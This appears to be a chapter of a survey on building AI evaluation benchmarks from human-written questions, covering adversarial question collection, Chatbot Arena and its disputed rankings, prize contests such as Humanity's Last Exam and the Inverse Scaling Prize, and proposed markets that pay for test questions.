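By 2023, language models could answer so many questions that amateurs struggled to write ones the models got wrong. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) recruited twelve teams of trivia enthusiasts and college students to write questions, and gave them more help than earlier crowds had received.

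Each writer started from a Wikipedia page whose title had to be the answer. While the writer typed, the screen showed guesses from two small language models, DistilBERT and T5. It also showed a search system's guess with the sentences found to support it, and highlighted the words that most influenced that guess. If the search system found the right answer, the writer could rephrase the question to remove the clue. ChatGPT was too slow to include in the live display, though the researchers knew that writers used it anyway. Writers could see afterwards whether ChatGPT had failed to answer their questions correctly.

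The teams wrote 399 questions, of which 184 went into a contest between eight human teams and four computer systems: DistilBERT, T5, ChatGPT and a search-based system.

| | Stumped all machines | Did not stump all machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stumped all human teams | 73 | 8 |
| Did not stump all human teams | 90 | 13 |

Every machine failed on 90 questions (49%) that at least one human team answered correctly. One was which islands a German admiral in Russian service named after an English captain, with the added clue that they were not named after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The captain, librettist and announcer all have the surname Gilbert, so the answer is the Gilbert Islands.

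Of the 163 questions that stumped every machine, 73 also stumped every human team. Without the human contest, a test-maker would have counted all 163 as successes. Some of the 73 may be valid questions about obscure facts, such as the colour of Real Madrid's shirts in the 2017 Champions League final, but they don't show a weakness specific to machines. Three of the four machines were weak even for 2023, so stumping all four was easier than it might seem.

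Trivia experts' questions were acceptable more often than college students' questions (57% compared with 38%). Rejected questions were often vague or subjective, such as those that asked about one of the "most popular" characters in video games.

The same group's AdvQA collection, which also began with 399 questions, ended up with 182. Sung and colleagues found in preliminary work that ordinary crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions. One question asked who led the final siege of Constantinople, but the answer depends on which siege counts as final. They therefore recruited trivia writers, had an expert editor revise the questions, and removed any that players or editors found unnatural or unclear. The prizes totaled $1,100 in gift cards.

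The group also tried to reward good questions, not just hard ones. The trivia contest scored each team of writers on three things: the gap in difficulty between humans and machines, how well the questions separated strong from weak players, and how much their difficulty for humans varied. But the formula counted only the size of the gap, so a question that was easy for machines and hard for people could earn as much as one that was hard for machines and easy for people. AdvScore, the group's measure from the previous section, corrects this by giving a negative score to questions that are easier for machines than for people.

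### Are the questions tuned to one model?

A question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another model that is no better overall. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that finding questions on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes would do terribly on a test made up entirely of questions it gets wrong.

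Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions. Model A answers 800 correctly, and a test-maker keeps only the 200 it gets wrong. Model B also answers 800 correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it should get about 160 of the 200 right, or 80%. Model C, an improved version of A, answers 900 correctly, and its 100 mistakes are all on questions A also gets wrong. It therefore scores only 50% on the test, although it is the best of the three models.

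A developer could exploit this by building a model that makes different mistakes from the target, but not fewer. The test also leaves out questions on skills the target has mastered, so it wouldn't reveal if a new model lacked them.

Nie and colleagues' results hint at the problem. On MultiNLI, whose questions were not written to fool a model, BERT scored about 87% and RoBERTa about 91%. On the round 2 questions, which the crowd had written against RoBERTa, a BERT model with no adversarial training scored 28.9%, while a RoBERTa model trained like the targets scored 19.3%. Both scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, but BERT scored higher than RoBERTa despite being the weaker model on MultiNLI.

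In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect more systematically with 18 models and four existing tests. They used a program to remove questions that were easy for a chosen target model, instead of asking people to write new ones. The program trains many simple classifiers on the target's internal representation of each question. It drops the questions that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest.

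Filtering with a stronger target model left harder questions. On MultiNLI, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target. But the ranking of the models changed with the target. Most models dropped several places when they had served as the target, and none moved up. The rankings were unstable partly because all the models scored between 35% and 45% after heavy filtering, so a few more right or wrong answers could change a model's rank.

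Five workers had originally labelled each item, and they had also agreed less on the items that remained after filtering. The stronger the target model, the lower their agreement. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The evidence on questions that people write is much more limited. Phang and colleagues examined Adversarial NLI and a similar reading test, and found that both were harder for all models and seemed especially hard for the targets, the models that the question writers were trying to fool. They tested only two of the targets, so they drew no firm conclusion. All the models also date from 2021 or earlier and are very small by current standards.

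The simplest way to reduce the problem is to use more than one target model. In rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, workers faced a randomly chosen model from a group of RoBERTa models on each attempt, so they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single one. But those models differed only in the random starting point of their training, so they probably shared many weaknesses. Dynabench's fourth round used two models with different designs. Phang and colleagues say that a varied group of targets could make the results fairer but wouldn't remove the ambiguous questions.

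Human answers help with those, as the trivia contest showed. They can't reveal whether a question is unfair to one particular model, because a clear question that people find easy can still depend on a quirk of that model.

A third answer, which Kiela and colleagues recommend, is to score models on the questions from every round, perhaps with less weight on older rounds, and on good conventional tests too. Otherwise, people could fail to notice that a new model has lost an ability that an earlier one had.

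Bowman and Dahl view adversarial competitions more favourably. In these, people attack several models separately, and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each, so no single model determines which questions all the models face. However, the result measures effort and can't be repeated exactly without the same people.

### How far repeated rounds can go

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study repeated rounds mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their first setting, which resembles the practice in Adversarial NLI, people find a model's mistakes, developers train a new model on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. They prove that the models improve at first but can stop improving after three rounds. Wrong labels, which can arise when annotators disagree, make the results worse.

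A simple example shows why early rounds help and later ones may not. Suppose a training method can reduce the error rate to 5% on any mixture of questions, but no lower. The first model fails on 5% of ordinary questions. People collect those failures, and developers train a second model on a mixture that is half ordinary questions and half failures. With a 5% error rate on the mixture, the second model gets at most 10% of the first model's failures wrong. So at most 0.5% of ordinary questions cause both models to fail, a tenth of the first model's error rate.

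After ten rounds of collection, the mixture contains ordinary questions and ten sets of failures. If these eleven parts are the same size, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could still fail on 55% of any one set. The newest failures are also such a small share of the training data that the model may hardly learn from them.

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a layered design, in which each step is a small series of rounds. It guarantees more progress than a single series but is much more complicated to run. They support both results with simulations on two well-known datasets.

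The theorem shows only that progress can stop after three rounds. In Dynabench's hate speech task, the models were still improving in the fourth round. The theorem is also about how much models gain from training on their mistakes. Even if that gain stops, new questions can still help compare models.

### Questions from ordinary users

Questions that people write to fool a model may be unlike anything a normal user would ask. Test makers can instead collect questions from people who want an answer.

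*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) took its questions from the discussion website Reddit, where people ask for advice on relationships, legal trouble and computer problems. Each evaluation used 200 popular requests from the previous two weeks. These were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the test avoided contamination as long as the researchers kept collecting new questions.

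These requests have no answer key, so Mechanical Turk workers compared each model's advice with the highest-voted human advice without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The best model, a version of T5 with extra training on 600,000 pieces of advice, won 14.5% of the comparisons, and GPT-3 won 4%. The second-most-popular human advice won 41%. Testing one model cost about $400. Zellers and colleagues did not post the models' advice on Reddit, because someone in real trouble might have followed it.

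Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, collects questions and judgements from its users. A user types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names.

The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results:

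P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance. The program looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared even if they have rarely been matched against each other.

The visitors are unpaid and bring new questions every day. But they choose what to ask and may not know whether an answer is correct, so the ratings reflect which answers they prefer, not necessarily which are most accurate. Votes are also slow to collect. By April 2024 the site had over a million, with more than 10,000 requests per model, far too many for a developer who wants to test a new version every few days.

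### BenchBuilder

BenchBuilder, the software behind the Arena-Hard-Auto test from the previous section, turns such requests into a fixed test. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena and filtered them in several stages:

1. The software removed duplicates, requests in languages other than English and conversations with more than one turn.
2. It grouped the remaining requests by meaning into about 4,000 topics. A language model gave each topic a name.
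3. GPT-4 Turbo scored each request from 0 to 7, with one point for each desirable quality: a specific request, specialist knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and practical use.
4. The software discarded requests that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. Just over 500 topics remained.
5. It chose 250 of these topics at random and took two requests from each, which gave 500 in all.

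The scoring cost about $500, or about $45 with Llama 3 70B, an open model that gave similar improvements. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, a set of about 500 science questions written by experts, at over $120,000. The two tests are not equivalent, because GPQA's price includes correct answers, while Arena-Hard-Auto has none and relies on a model judge.

To check the scores, Li and colleagues had three other models rate 200 requests. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the models' majority rating 85.6% of the time. This shows that language models largely agree on what a good request looks like, but no person checked whether they were right.

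The filter nevertheless improved the test's agreement with human votes. In the WildChat comparison from the previous section, the agreement score with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 88.6% for the filtered set and 36.4% for the random set. The rank correlations were 91.5% and 45.5%, respectively.

Running Arena-Hard-Auto on a new model costs about $20. The judge compares each answer with the baseline model's twice, in opposite orders, because judges may favour whichever answer comes first. Agreement with Chatbot Arena depended heavily on the choice of judge. It was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining it with Gemini reduced this bias and raised agreement to 91.5%.

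The filter also favours technical topics. Game development and mathematical proofs score highly, whereas advice on flirty text messages does not. Arena-Hard-Auto therefore measures how models handle difficult technical requests more than how they handle what visitors typically ask. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias, as well as the lack of longer conversations and other languages.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

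Chatbot Arena's ranking became important for publicity, which gave developers a reason to optimise for it. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version reached second place, but the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The organisation behind the site, by then called LMArena, updated its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

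Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions and could choose which one to publish. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, and chance moves each measured rating up or down by about 10 points. The highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points above the true value, and the developer gains those points if the site publishes that rating. Rating the chosen version only on new votes removes this gain. If the versions really differ, though, the developer still learns which one visitors prefer.

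The other main complaint was that the site's data were shared unequally. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. They then trained a model with and without data from the site. Its success rate on Arena-Hard-Auto was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with them. This is good evidence that the data help with the kind of request visitors make. But Arena-Hard-Auto uses a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's rating from human votes would have risen.

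LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that one developer choosing to submit more did not make the process unfair to others. It said it published ratings only for models available to the public, so developers could not simply report their best private result. It also disputed the paper's simulations and several of its figures. It rejected the call to publish results for unreleased models but was open to changing how often it shows each model to visitors.

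The reply is a better answer to the complaint about luck than to the one about data, because a developer that tests many versions sees more of the site's requests and votes than one that tests a single model, even if both follow the same rules.

LMArena began as a university project, became a company in 2025, and raised $100 million from investors that May. It later began selling evaluation services to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

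## Prize contests and open calls for questions

Few visitors to Chatbot Arena ask questions that require doctoral-level knowledge. Organisers who want such questions from many fields can announce a public call, set rules for entries, and reward contributors with prize money, authorship of the resulting paper, or both. Depending on the call, contributors submit single questions or a complete test.

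### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It covers more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models already scored over 90% on older tests such as MMLU.

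The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI paid for the prizes, organisers from both bodies judged the entries, and neither the organisers nor Scale AI's staff could win.

Each question had to be the contributor's own work, with one precise answer that experts would accept and a quick web search would not find. It could be multiple choice, with at least five options, or ask for a short exact answer. The contributor also had to supply a detailed solution. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

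Each question then went through three steps:

1. Software put the question to several leading models. Text questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview, and questions with an image went to the first four. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that might be a lucky guess.
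2. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field scored the question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. Each question received between one and three reviews.
3. The organisers, and reviewers who had done especially careful work in step 2, scored the improved questions again. The organisers then approved the best ones.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, which failed on about 13,000 questions. The first release, in January 2025, contained 3,000 questions, according to Phan and colleagues' original summary. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* later listed 2,700, and the final public set has 2,500. After the release, the organisers removed questions with serious errors and those a model could easily answer by searching the web. They also keep a private set to check whether models have merely learned the public questions.

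One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse from the Hebrew Bible and asks which syllables end in a consonant, based on recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition.

The models did very badly at launch. These are their scores on the text questions, which all of them could attempt:

| Model | Used to screen questions | Score |
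|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The scores are low partly by design, since the screen removed most questions these models could answer. They are above zero because a model does not always give the same answer. A model that gets a question right on one try in five will miss it during screening 80% of the time, and if the question enters the exam, the model will still get it right on one try in five. Phan and colleagues warn that small differences near zero are therefore poor evidence of progress.

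As in adversarial collection by crowds, the comparison between o1 and the two models below it in the table puts o1 at a slight disadvantage, because o1 was used to help screen the questions. But the questions were also hard for Grok 2, which scored only 3.2% although it was not used for screening.

The models were also badly overconfident. The confidence they stated for each answer differed from their actual accuracy by 73 to 89 percentage points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps.

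Phan and colleagues thought a model could plausibly score above 50% on the exam by the end of 2025, but progress was slightly slower. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The same article puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Experts dispute some of the recorded answers, so even a perfect model might score well below 100%.

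Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations" and uses a set named HLE-Diamond in the company's main index instead. Phan and colleagues never claimed that a high score on the exam would mean a model could do research on its own, because every question is closed-ended and has a known answer.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked the public for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so these exceptions might reveal flaws in how developers train models. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Inverse Scaling*.

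An entry consisted of at least 300 examples with their correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest had two rounds so that first-round entrants could see their results, read the reviewers' comments and submit a better version.

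The organisers used two checks to exclude tasks that only seemed to qualify. Entrants could have picked examples that happened to suit GPT-3, so the organisers also tested each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Because a wrong answer key can make weaker models score higher than stronger ones, they also had people answer at least 50 random examples from each winning task. These answers matched the recorded ones 98% to 100% of the time.

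The contest received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second, including revised ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) counts over eighty different tasks among these. Eleven tasks won a third prize, one more than planned. No task was good enough for a second prize or the grand prize, so the organisers awarded $55,000 out of a possible $250,000.

McKenzie and colleagues sort the eleven winning tasks by the likely cause of the failure:

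- In four tasks, the model follows what it remembers from training instead of the instruction. Asked to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, larger models correct the typo more often than smaller ones.
- In one task, the model seems to imitate bad reasoning in its training data. It learns that P implies Q and that Q is false, and has to conclude that P is false.
- In four tasks, the model does an easier task in place of the real one. For example, it has to round a number to a certain count of significant figures, but rounds to that many decimal places.
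- In two tasks, the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. The prompt describes several bets in which the good ones won and the bad ones lost, then asks about a bet whose result doesn't match its odds. The model judges the bet by how it turned out.

On several of these tasks, the trend reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* retested all eleven on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Its explanation is that small models can do neither the easy task nor the real one, so they guess; medium-sized models have learned the easy task, so they consistently give the wrong answer; and large enough models can recognise the real task and ignore the easy one. McKenzie and colleagues saw the opposite on one winning task, where performance improved with size and then got worse.

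A contest can award a prize for a trend across model sizes that does not hold in the next generation of models. The tasks still work as tests of particular weaknesses, such as whether a later model repeats a typo or corrects it, even if the trend disappears.

Finding problems on which small models beat large ones may not require a contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searched 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks and found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the large ones 41.5%. This gap is less impressive than it looks because the paper selected problems that showed one, and with enough problems, small models will beat large ones on a few by luck.

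### BIG-bench

Anyone could submit a task to BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), and the reviews were public. There were no prizes, but people whose tasks passed review were listed as authors on the BIG-bench paper. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), reviewers judged each task on ten criteria, and the collection grew to more than 200 tasks.

BIG-bench's organisers kept the call open because tests were quickly becoming too easy for models. On SuperGLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, models had overtaken people in less than 18 months. An open collection can add new tasks as models master the old ones. BIG-bench also accepted very small tasks, which the Inverse Scaling Prize ruled out by requiring at least 300 examples. The open call brought in tasks in languages other than English.

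Authorship alone thus attracted more than 200 complete tasks. The effect of prize money is harder to isolate because the contests with prizes also offered authorship. The Inverse Scaling Prize paper lists the winners as authors, and Humanity's Last Exam offered both money and authorship from the start. The exam drew nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

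Authorship seems to have been a strong incentive for contributors. After the exam's release, the organisers reopened the call because other researchers wanted to take part, and they received thousands more submissions. Phan and colleagues mention no new prize money for this round, but they list the late contributors as authors. The accepted questions were about as hard and as good as the first ones, and became a second private set. However, the exam was already well known by then, so a new project might not attract as many people without prizes.

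### Contests for whole tests

Some recent contests ask entrants to design an entire test, including the questions, the marking and the software to run it.

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition opened in March 2024 and closed in February 2025. It asked for benchmarks that measure or help improve AI safety in robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Entrants could submit either a paper published after the competition opened or a detailed write-up with source code. According to the announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, the code and data had to be public by default, but the organisers would decide case by case whether to publish data on dangerous capabilities.

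SafeBench, a prize contest for AI safety benchmarks, received nearly a hundred entries and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three won $50,000 each, and the other five received $100,000 in total. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the prizes.

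At least some of the winning work would probably have been done without the prize. One first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests how well AI agents perform tasks while under attack. Its developers, Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, had already released it and presented it at a leading conference. Another went to Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from an established research group, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The contest accepted published papers, so entering could take little extra work, which may help explain the large number of entries.

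In 2026, Google DeepMind held a contest for new work at much shorter notice. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) set out the terms. The company had proposed ten mental abilities that artificial general intelligence would need, and it wanted tests for the five where existing tests had the largest gaps: learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April on Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions, where entrants could build their tests and run them on leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the best two entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

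In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon says that he and a teammate won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In one, the player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player has to drop the old plan. In one run, a Claude Haiku model wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started, even though the farm could no longer be ready in time.

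The account also shows that a complete test can require a lot of computing. Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game could last 20 turns or more, so testing one model could take about 16,000 replies. The designer added rules to stop a game once the result was clear, and Kaggle gave him a larger computing allowance.

There is little evidence that the test measures what it should. Only five people tried the games, and all found them easy, whereas Google DeepMind's own proposal calls for a representative sample of adults. zxsimon also says that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real use or show that its results hold under different prompts. A month may be too short for such checks.

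### How the payment rule shapes the entries

The contests differ greatly in how much prize money there was for each entry:

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Prizes | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | About 13,000 that passed the models | 550 | About $38 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 awarded | 99 | 11 | About $556 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 | About $2,500 |

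If a question for Humanity's Last Exam took three hours to write and check, contributors earned an average of about $13 an hour, and less if the time spent on questions that the models answered is included. Few professors would work for that pay alone, so those who contributed may have thought their own chances of winning a prize were much higher than average, or cared more about authorship or the challenge.

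The exam's prize pool comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, compared with more than $240 per question for GPQA, a science test written by experts. The $200 figure leaves out the organisers' and reviewers' time, so the true difference in cost is unclear.

Rewarding people for questions that models get wrong lets faulty questions through much more easily than sound ones, because a model nearly always "fails" a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and no model's answer ever matched one. All 3,500 would have passed the screening by models and made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

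The reviewers could not easily catch every error, because they were supposed to spend three to five minutes on each question and did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. The organisers focused more on a related problem, questions that stump models without testing advanced knowledge. The second review had a separate category for these, which included questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program.

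The rule also favours obscure facts. An anatomist who wants to beat six models has a better chance with a question about a little-known hummingbird bone than with a difficult one about the human heart, which textbooks cover at length. The hummingbird question may be sound, but a model's answer to it is little evidence of how the model would help a doctor. Humanity's Last Exam explicitly allowed difficult trivia.

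In its newest contest, Google is trying to avoid obscure questions by asking the public for everyday ones that current models still get wrong. The contest accompanies Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple questions that Google announced on 24 November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Submissions close on 15 December, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) puts the prizes at $50,000.

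The existing set shows what Google is looking for. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe writing the original questions themselves and trying each one four times on five models. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This screen is much looser than that of Humanity's Last Exam, and it can admit questions that models only occasionally get wrong. If every model had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have a 33% chance of being kept.

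A question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The first two conditions make a wrong answer key much easier to spot, because almost anyone can check it. The third favours embarrassing mistakes over ones that waste users' time or money. The questions are still useful for measuring consistency. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question.

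Prizes for only the best entries can reward similar questions very differently. In Humanity's Last Exam, the question ranked 50th earned $5,000, the next one $500 and the 551st nothing, even though the differences in quality may have been tiny. The judges also had to compare questions from over a hundred subjects, and it is hard to say whether a good chemistry question is better than a good one about poetry.

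Someone with a modest but useful question has little reason to enter such a contest. A lawyer might notice, for example, that a popular model confuses two kinds of lease. A test for law firms might need fifty questions of that kind, but this one isn't hard enough to win a prize, and the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench would not have accepted a single question.

Authorship is a better reward for small contributions, since one accepted question is enough to earn it. But it gives people little reason to improve a question that reviewers would already accept, and it can reward quantity. Humanity's Last Exam ranked its contributors by their number of accepted questions. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University had the second-highest total, 73, according to SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026). That is nearly 3% of the public exam, while the average contributor supplied two or three questions.

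## Markets that pay for test questions

A market could pay a lawyer for a single useful question that wouldn't win a prize in a contest. Evidence markets, which Hossain and colleagues proposed in June 2026, would pay traders for test questions as well as for forecasts about which model is better. The proposal includes a design and proofs but no experiment. Two of its four authors work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the idea because it runs a market platform called Delphi.

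### How a market scoring rule pays

Most prediction markets need a buyer for every seller. If only a few people care which model reads contracts better, a trader may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule, which lets people trade with a sponsor's software instead of with each other.

The software publishes a probability for each outcome. Anyone can replace these probabilities with their own, and receives or pays money once the outcome is known:

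payoff = β log(new probability) − β log(previous probability)

Both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred, and log is the natural logarithm. Doubling the liquidity parameter β doubles every gain and loss.

The trader from the first section lowers model A's chance of beating model B from 60% to 45%, which raises B's from 40% to 55%. If β is 100 and B wins, she earns 100 × log(0.55/0.40), or 31.8. If A wins, she loses 28.8.

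She does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks B has a 55% chance, reporting 55% gives her an expected gain of 4.6. Reporting 50% lowers the expected gain to 4.1, and reporting 70% gives her an expected loss of 0.4.

The sponsor knows the maximum loss in advance. Each payoff compares a forecast with the one before it, so when the payoffs are added up, the forecasts in between cancel out and the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. If n outcomes start out equally likely, the sponsor loses the most when the final forecast gives the true outcome 100%. That loss is β log n, which is 69.3 for two outcomes and 230 for ten if β is 100.

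A trader who loses might not pay. Platforms therefore usually sell shares, each of which pays 1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The software calculates

C = β log(exp(s₁/β) + … + exp(sₙ/β))

where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of shares sold in each outcome, and charges the trader the increase in C. With β at 100 and two equally likely outcomes, moving A to 60% means buying 40.5 shares for 22.3. If A wins, the trader makes a profit of 18.2, exactly what the scoring rule would pay. If A loses, the software already has the trader's 22.3.

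### Paying for improvement on a test

In 2011, Abernethy and Frongillo extended this idea from forecasts to machine learning in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. They wanted to improve on contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve Netflix's film rating predictions by 10%. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than the same $1 million. Competitors also had good reason to keep their methods secret, so most of the losing teams' work was wasted.

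In Abernethy and Frongillo's mechanism, the organiser publishes a current solution, such as a formula that predicts ratings. Anyone can change the solution by betting that the change will improve it. When betting closes, the organiser reveals the test data and pays each participant according to how much their change reduced the error.

Suppose the first formula has an error of 0.30 and the organiser pays 1,000 for each unit of error removed. One participant reduces the error to 0.25, a second raises it to 0.27, and a third reduces it to 0.22. The first earns 50, the second loses 20 and the third earns 50. The organiser pays a net total of 80, which is the value of reducing the error from 0.30 to 0.22. To make sure the second participant pays, the mechanism can require a deposit large enough to cover any loss.

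This mechanism pays for better solutions, but the organiser has to supply the test. In evidence markets, traders supply the test for models that already exist. Frongillo has since joined Gensyn as head of research.

### What evidence adds to the payoff

Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses, which commit one party to a contract to cover another's losses. A litigator submits a clause that GPT-5 misreads and Claude reads correctly. She receives money for the clause without betting on either model. Other participants can bet without submitting a clause, or do both.

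To make this possible, Hossain and colleagues let β fall as good questions accumulate. The platform adds up the quality of all accepted questions, for example with the discriminative score (failures divided by successes). With only two models, a question scores 1 if exactly one of them answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The payoff becomes

payoff = β_new log(new probability) − β_old log(previous probability)

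where β_old and β_new are the values before and after the trader's evidence. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by a smaller β brings it closer to zero. That difference is the trader's payment for the evidence.

Suppose the litigator's evidence cuts β from 100 to 80 while the two models are at even odds, and she leaves the forecast alone. β times the logarithm rises from −69.3 to −55.5, so she earns 13.9 whichever model wins. If the market's odds were 95:5, she would earn 1.0 if the favourite won and 59.9 if it lost. Her expected payment would be 4.0 if those odds were right, or 30.5 if the true odds were even. She cannot lose money by lowering β while leaving the forecast unchanged.

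For traders who report their true beliefs q after a previous forecast p, the expected payoff has two parts:

expected payoff = β_old × Σ q log(q/p) + (β_old − β_new) × H(q)

The first part pays for changing the forecast and is zero if q equals p. The second pays for evidence. The entropy of the forecast, H(q) = −Σ q log q, measures uncertainty, so it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

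If a trader moves an even forecast to 70:30 and supplies the same evidence, the forecast is worth 8.2 and the evidence 12.2, for a total of 20.4. Unlike the litigator, this trader can lose money, because the actual payoff is 40.8 if the favoured model wins and −27.0 if it loses.

The sponsor's maximum loss is still the starting β times log n, or 69.3 with two models. This limit covers payments for both forecasts and questions, so the sponsor can set a budget before anyone submits anything.

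The design also works with shares, but when evidence lowers β, the same number of shares produces more extreme prices. If a model stands at 60% and β falls from 100 to 80, its price rises to 62.4% although nobody has bought a share. This happens even if the new question favours the other model, and the next trader has to correct the price.

Other people may want to trade while a question is being checked, so the software charges them the most they might owe and later refunds any excess. Suppose a pending question could cut β from 100 to 80, and a trader buys 40.5 shares in one of two equally priced models. The software charges 22.8, the cost at a β of 80. If the judge rejects the question, β stays at 100, the cost is 22.3, and the trader gets 0.5 back.

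### Settling a market on its own questions

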